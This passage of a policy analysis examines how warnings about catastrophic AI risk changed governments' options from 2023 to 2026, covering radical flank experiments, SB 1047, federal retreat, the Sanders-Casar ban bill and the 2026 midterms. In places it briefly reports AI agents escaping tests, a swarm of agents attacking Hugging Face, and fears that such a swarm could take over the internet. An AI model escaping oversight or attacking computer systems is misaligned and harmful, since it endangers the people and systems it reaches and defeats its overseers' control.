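A warning can also backfire without causing a panic, if listeners decide they want the technology for themselves. The researcher Richard Ngo argued in his essay *On Pessimization* that raising awareness without concrete proposals can feed the race it was meant to prevent, and that worry about AI helped to create OpenAI. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that his country would "only encourage superintelligence", but his speech is poor evidence of how he reacted to the warnings, because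 Common Dreams thought he did not know the word had a specific meaning.

### Whether extreme demands help moderates

MIRI argued that having its demands under discussion helps even if they are unpopular. A minister might find it easier to propose licences for AI companies when others are demanding a shutdown. Sociologists call this a *radical flank effect*, in which a movement's more extreme members raise or lower support for its moderates. Support can fall if the public decides that the whole movement is unreasonable.

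Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, separated a group's demands from its behaviour, though the two usually go together. In the larger of two experiments, about 1,650 people read about a climate group that wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones and bottles at oil workers' cars. Everybody then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

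When the first group was violent, people supported the second one more, by about 0.14 standard deviations, and were somewhat more willing to sign its petitions or go to its events. The moderates looked less radical compared with the stone-throwers, and people identified with them more. The first group's demands made no significant difference to how people saw the second group.

An experiment on animal rights with about 1,100 people gave similar results, except that an extreme demand made people identify slightly more with the moderates. It did not make them support the moderates more. Demanding an end to all human use of animals, instead of improvements to farms, lowered support for the group making the demand from 4.5 to 2.5. Violent or disruptive tactics lowered it less, from 3.9 to 3.0.

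This counts against MIRI's argument, because MIRI makes an extreme demand by moderate means. It publishes books, talks to officials and leaves protests to others. If the experiments apply to AI, its call for a shutdown will reduce its own support without increasing support for groups that ask for licensing.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself. Its examples of such tactics included inflammatory language, so an angry article could do some of this damage. Simpson and colleagues found no such harm to the wider cause, perhaps because their participants also had a moderate group to support. Evidence from other campaigns is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 people. A radical group raised support for moderates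 in one experiment, while in the other its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

Simpson's participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made them more likely to contrast the two. In a real debate, opponents can blur the difference. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, for instance, give a single account of panic that includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and companies building it.

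The experiments also measured support for groups, but a minister needs support for policies. A voter who would never join a campaign for licences might still choose them as a compromise once a ban is also an option. A company that opposes licences might accept them if it thought the alternative was a ban. Either effect could make MIRI's argument right, and neither depends much on how the public feels about campaigners.

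### Which disagreements are about the danger

People who already think the danger from AI is serious still disagree about how others will react to warnings and proposed laws. Even if everyone in this dispute agreed that superintelligence had a 50% chance of killing everybody, Soares and the drafter of SB 1047 would still disagree about whether a milder bill would have passed, and Trippenbach and colleagues would still advise campaigners to talk about jobs.

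The technopanic charge would mostly disappear, since few people would mind losing some useful products to avoid those odds. Much of the case for relying on resilience would disappear too. Belrose would have less reason to expect researchers to make AI safe in time, but she could still argue that a badly enforced pause would make things worse.

If everyone agreed instead that the chance of catastrophe was one in a million, MIRI's case would fail, but the case for a campaign about children and chatbots would be as strong as before. One reader who replied to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* on the forum LessWrong made roughly this argument. The reader praised its honesty but attacked Yudkowsky's record of predicting how AI would develop, so advice about tone would not have helped MIRI persuade them.

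The disagreements about people are much easier to test. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports enough meetings for a small experiment. ControlAI could cover both extinction and jobs in every briefing, choose at random which comes first, and record which bills the lawmakers later supported. Nothing would be hidden from anyone, since only the order would change.

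## How warnings about AI changed governments' options from 2023 to 2026

People disagree about how to warn politicians about AI, and what governments did after the warnings of 2023 to 2026 offers some evidence. A government's room to manoeuvre is hard to observe because there is no record of which policies a president could adopt without losing the next election. The measures that officials and legislators seriously discussed before and after a warning are only a rough substitute because a member of Congress can propose a bill that has no chance of passing.

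It is harder still to show that a warning caused a change. A warning can't have caused a bill that sponsors had announced before the warning appeared. It is a more plausible cause if officials quoted it, or if their measure addresses the danger it described rather than some other complaint about AI. In several cases, the only evidence is that the change came after the warning.

### Testing instead of a pause

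In early 2023 the American government offered companies voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI, and the British government was about to announce that it would leave the subject to existing regulators without passing a new law. The European Union had been working on an AI Act since 2021, but the original proposal dealt mainly with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency to people who saw only what it could do at the time, and that most policymakers saw little reason to interfere.

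On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. If the companies refused, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for specialised regulators, outside audits and rules about who pays when AI does harm. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which did not recommend any policy.

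No laboratory paused AI development, and no government tried to force one to, but policymakers did consider milder measures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable systems, and in September a Democratic and a Republican senator published a plan for such licensing. In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems before release. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers of the largest systems to give the government their safety test results.

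In November 2023 Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union acknowledged that AI might do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced systems. In December negotiators in Brussels agreed that the AI Act would require developers of the most capable general-purpose systems to test them and report serious incidents.

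The evidence that warnings helped is strongest for Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction sentence in his October speech announcing the British institute, but he also said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not rush to regulate. He used a warning about extinction to justify hiring people to test AI systems, which required almost nothing of voters. But he may not have needed the public statement, because on 24 May, six days before it appeared, he had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies. If their private advice persuaded him, public opinion had little to do with the change.

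In other cases, there are stronger explanations than the warnings. ChatGPT's success would have drawn legislators' attention without them, and the European Union had begun work on its AI law two years before the 2023 warnings. Biden's executive order also dealt with fraud, discrimination and jobs. His deputy chief of staff later said that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had given the president more to worry about, much as *The Day After* had affected Reagan.

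The call for a pause may have made licences and testing look moderate. That would be a radical flank effect, but the only evidence for it is that the call came first. Altman also had a commercial reason to accept licences, since a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor.

Governments may not have lost much by not taking up the proposed pause. Amodei signed the extinction statement but still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. The systems of the time could not act on their own in any coherent way or deceive people much, so researchers who wanted to fix those problems would have had little to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares this to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Supporters of the pause could answer that governments also needed time to write laws, and could have used it regardless of what the systems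 could do.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted a law on catastrophic risks from AI. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a system down. The state could have sued them if a system caused a disaster. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

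In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out systems by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because small, specialised systems might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was being used for something risky, and he wanted rules that could adapt as the evidence changed.

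These are arguments for a flexible policy, but SB 1047 was already fairly flexible. Companies could have built any system they liked if they took precautions, and the state could later have changed which systems the law covered. The criticism would apply more to a bill that banned large systems.

Newsom faced pressure mostly from opponents of regulation, not from a public insisting on a ban. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. He began his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter, because a governor may worry about his state's biggest industry without being lobbied. He was not against regulating AI in general, since he had just signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills on subjects such as faked images.

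### A new president and a new vocabulary

The retreat in Washington has a clearer cause, the 2024 election. That July the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, the main federal rule on catastrophic risk. Donald Trump won and revoked the order on his return to office, then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Few voters can have chosen him for his views on AI, as other subjects decided the election.

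In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned the Europeans against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Britain said one reason was that the declaration did too little to address national security. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Competition with China was a prominent concern because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a system that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost.

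The American safety institute also survived, under other names. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that lawmakers are likely to ask how its mission has changed and whether it has lost capacity and independence. Still, a later government that wants to test AI systems will have an existing office to build on, just as Japan had existing reactors it could restart.

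The administration and its allies also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House then opposed individual bills. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there.

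Four months later Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won 69.5% of the vote. People vote in a primary for many reasons, but his bill evidently did not turn Republican voters against him. It was the federal government that limited Utah's options.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. They included prominent AI researchers, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. No government adopted the proposal at the time. Within a year legislators in Washington and London had proposed bans, but the timing alone doesn't show that the statement prompted them. The American bill is also stricter than the signatories' proposal, since it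 sets no condition for ending the ban.

Amodei's account of these years suggests why warnings achieved so little. He writes that safety advocates, including his own company, mostly asked for measures that would keep later options open, such as transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on AI's effect on jobs. These "felt like all that was possible" while the technology's larger effects were yet to come. He also admits that nobody could have designed the right policies in detail, even if governments had wanted them.

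### Employees ask for the option to slow down

By early summer 2026, the measures under discussion in Washington were mostly mild. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share advanced systems with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A draft House bill would have frozen state AI laws for three years. Another, the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covered transparency, audits and incident reports, but would have stopped states from making their own rules on those subjects. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

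On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. They believed that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country would slow down alone while its competitors carried on, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace.

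The signatories were asking for an option rather than a policy. Having that option would almost by definition give policymakers more room to manoeuvre, even if they never used it. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that asking only for an option let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work that the US government would lead, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

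OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter, which could also explain the attention the letter received. The disclosure explains the letter's contents less well, because the signatories wrote about automated research and did not mention the attack. Metz and Ghaffary also report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic had already said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause.

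The effects of the attack are also hard to separate from those of the warnings. People outside the two companies learned about the attack because the companies announced it. Criminals often break into computer systems, and this does not usually lead to calls to ban software. Years of warnings about losing control of AI may have led people to see this break-in as the start of something worse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

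### The bill, the essay and the president

Sanders announced the Sanders-Casar bill on 3 September, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, came too late to have prompted it. Sanders's office gave the summer's incidents as the reason. It also pointed out that AI companies had said they would stop if their technology became too hard to control, but had done nothing meaningful to back this up. Also in September, ten House members from both parties cited escaped agents when they urged their leaders to speed up the pending bills.

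The researchers' warnings may have won support for the bill after it was announced. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that Coxon was right. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at above 10%, Common Dreams reported. When Sanders and Casar presented the full bill on 23 September, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules, according to the same article.

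Some people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that broke it. These penalties make the definition of superintelligence important. A summary described by MeriTalk covered systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition Common Dreams quoted on 23 September covered systems that exceed human performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Some people think today's best systems are close to meeting the earlier definition. Officials would therefore still have to decide which systems a permanent ban covers.

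Amodei asked for less than Sanders. He wanted companies to improve their systems more slowly, but said this did not mean halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023, neither of them public opinion. AI was starting to help build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

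Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei that weekend, but on 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called the opposition to AI and data centres a conspiracy that pleased only China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The warnings also frightened investors, and technology shares slipped that Monday. Digi24, a Romanian news site, reported that any chance of an immediate bipartisan deal vanished once Trump called the warnings a hoax.

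Amodei's position in the industry gave critics an easy reply. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, told the companies to slow down if their systems scared them and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public and was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Sacks and Karpf had similar suspicions but drew opposite conclusions. Sacks wanted no new rules, while Karpf thought regulation shapes what companies find profitable.

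### The voluntary accord

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting guardrails, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord did not rule out later regulation, but Trump encouraged the companies to police themselves.

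The accord's contents suggest that the warnings had some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed 17 days earlier. People who were angry about data centres had not asked for safety auditors. But the elections were five weeks away and AI had become a political liability for Trump, so he had a reason to sign something, and the companies had a reason to prefer an agreement without penalties to a law that imposed them.

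The accord may have given Trump a way to answer the public's concern without changing his policy. If opinion on AI follows Wlezien's thermostatic model, in which people want less further action once they see the government act, the accord could also have reduced demand for a binding law. The elections came too soon afterwards, and with too much else going on, to tell whether it had these effects.

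### Newsom's second decision

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced a similar question twice. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest systems. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to consider whether an "off switch" should be compulsory for the most advanced ones, Digi24 reports. The order also sped up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

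His beliefs about AI may have changed less than his circumstances. AI agents had since escaped from tests, Californian voters were losing confidence in the technology, and several of the companies that had opposed SB 1047 were calling for more oversight. He was also a likely candidate for president in 2028. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and another possible candidate, announced his own plan to regulate AI the following week. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these mattered, but studying an off switch commits a governor to much less than signing a law that requires one.

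### Europe and China

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded to the warnings in her annual speech in September by joining the calls for a pause, Digi24 reports. She argued that if the people developing the technology were being clear, Europe should be too, and she invited the leading laboratories to discuss how the European Union could support their efforts. This was a change of tone, because the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI and preparing to invest billions in computing. Because the EU has almost no companies at the frontier, it would lose less than the United States from a slowdown, but it also has less power to bring one about.

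American warnings also had to convince Beijing. China voiced concern that the calls for a slowdown were a coordinated attempt to hold it back, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Amodei's essay made that easy to believe because it proposed cooperation while supporting continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In Putnam's terms, the essay addressed the domestic and international tables at once. It may have suited American voters who feared losing the race but made China less willing to accept an agreement.

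After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the US and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. The channel would help if a swarm of AI agents crossed a border, and the talks might later make a larger agreement possible, but neither limits what anyone may build. The public evidence doesn't establish what led to these measures, but the summer's incidents are a more likely cause than the calls for a slowdown, since Trump had just rejected those calls and the channel deals with incidents.

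Sanders argued that the United States could do much more. He compared the task to nuclear arms control and said Reagan had been smart enough to negotiate with Gorbachev. The comparison helps him because Republicans admire Reagan, but Reagan negotiated about weapons that both countries could count.

### What followed the elections of 3 November

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Their victory changed what legislators could pass more than any warning had, but it is much less clear that warnings about AI caused it.

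Most voters in the exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI had decided few people's votes outside some local races. Voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. People opposed data centres partly because of noise and electricity bills, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

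The bills that followed are better evidence that the warnings mattered. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build new ones. The employees' statement and Amodei's essay had both warned of this danger, and concern about electricity costs would not explain such a rule. Her new version would also let states keep stricter laws. The earlier version would have expanded the federal government's options on AI but restricted those of states such as California and Utah.

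Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the committee responsible, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Another draft by Trahan would let people sue developers when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. Some Democrats want AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. Senior House Democrats have asked five companies to report serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. Amodei has proposed legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

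More drastic measures are still under discussion. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence the day after the election. A new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze, to halt all development of the most advanced AI. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. Sanders said in December that AI development should count as a national emergency. So far the calls for a ban have not displaced the partial measures, and legislators who support a ban have not yet had to decide whether to vote for something weaker.

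Any law still needs Republican support. The Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so with every member voting the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted binding rules, but he signed the accord. Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could persuade him to sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, and expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027. National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility and gives the best odds to children's online safety and controls on chip exports.

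Congress could tighten limits on chip sales to China, as safety advocates have sought for years, mainly because of fears about espionage. Stories about Soviet spies had a similar effect on the atomic energy bill in 1946. New limits on chips could also make China less willing to agree to anything else.

By 4 December 2026, Congress had not agreed which of these ideas to put into law. The table below describes the options under discussion, so an episode can be listed as widening them even though little became binding.

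| Episode | Measures discussed before | Measures discussed after | Effect on options | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of 2023 | Voluntary guidance in the US and Britain; EU rules mainly on particular uses | Government testing, compulsory reporting and licences; EU duties for the most capable systems | Widened | Sunak quoted the extinction statement. Elsewhere, ChatGPT and an EU law already in progress may explain as much. |
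| Veto of SB 1047 and federal retreat, 2024–25 | Shutdown ability, audits and liability in California; federal reporting of test results | A milder California law on transparency and incidents; no federal reporting rule; attempts to stop state laws | Narrowed | Industry opposed SB 1047, and a new president revoked Biden's order. Public demands for a ban played no visible part. |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Transparency laws and chip controls | Much the same until the summer of 2026 | No change at first | No government took it up. Later bills to ban superintelligence followed it, but nothing shows that it caused them. |
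| Warnings of July to December 2026 | Voluntary sharing of systems with the US government; stalled bills on audits and incident reports | Compulsory audits, shutdown switches, limits on self-improving AI, a pause and a ban | Widened in Congress and California; little change in what Trump would accept | Legislators cited the incidents, and the elections gave Democrats control of Congress. New rules on self-improving AI match the warnings most closely. |
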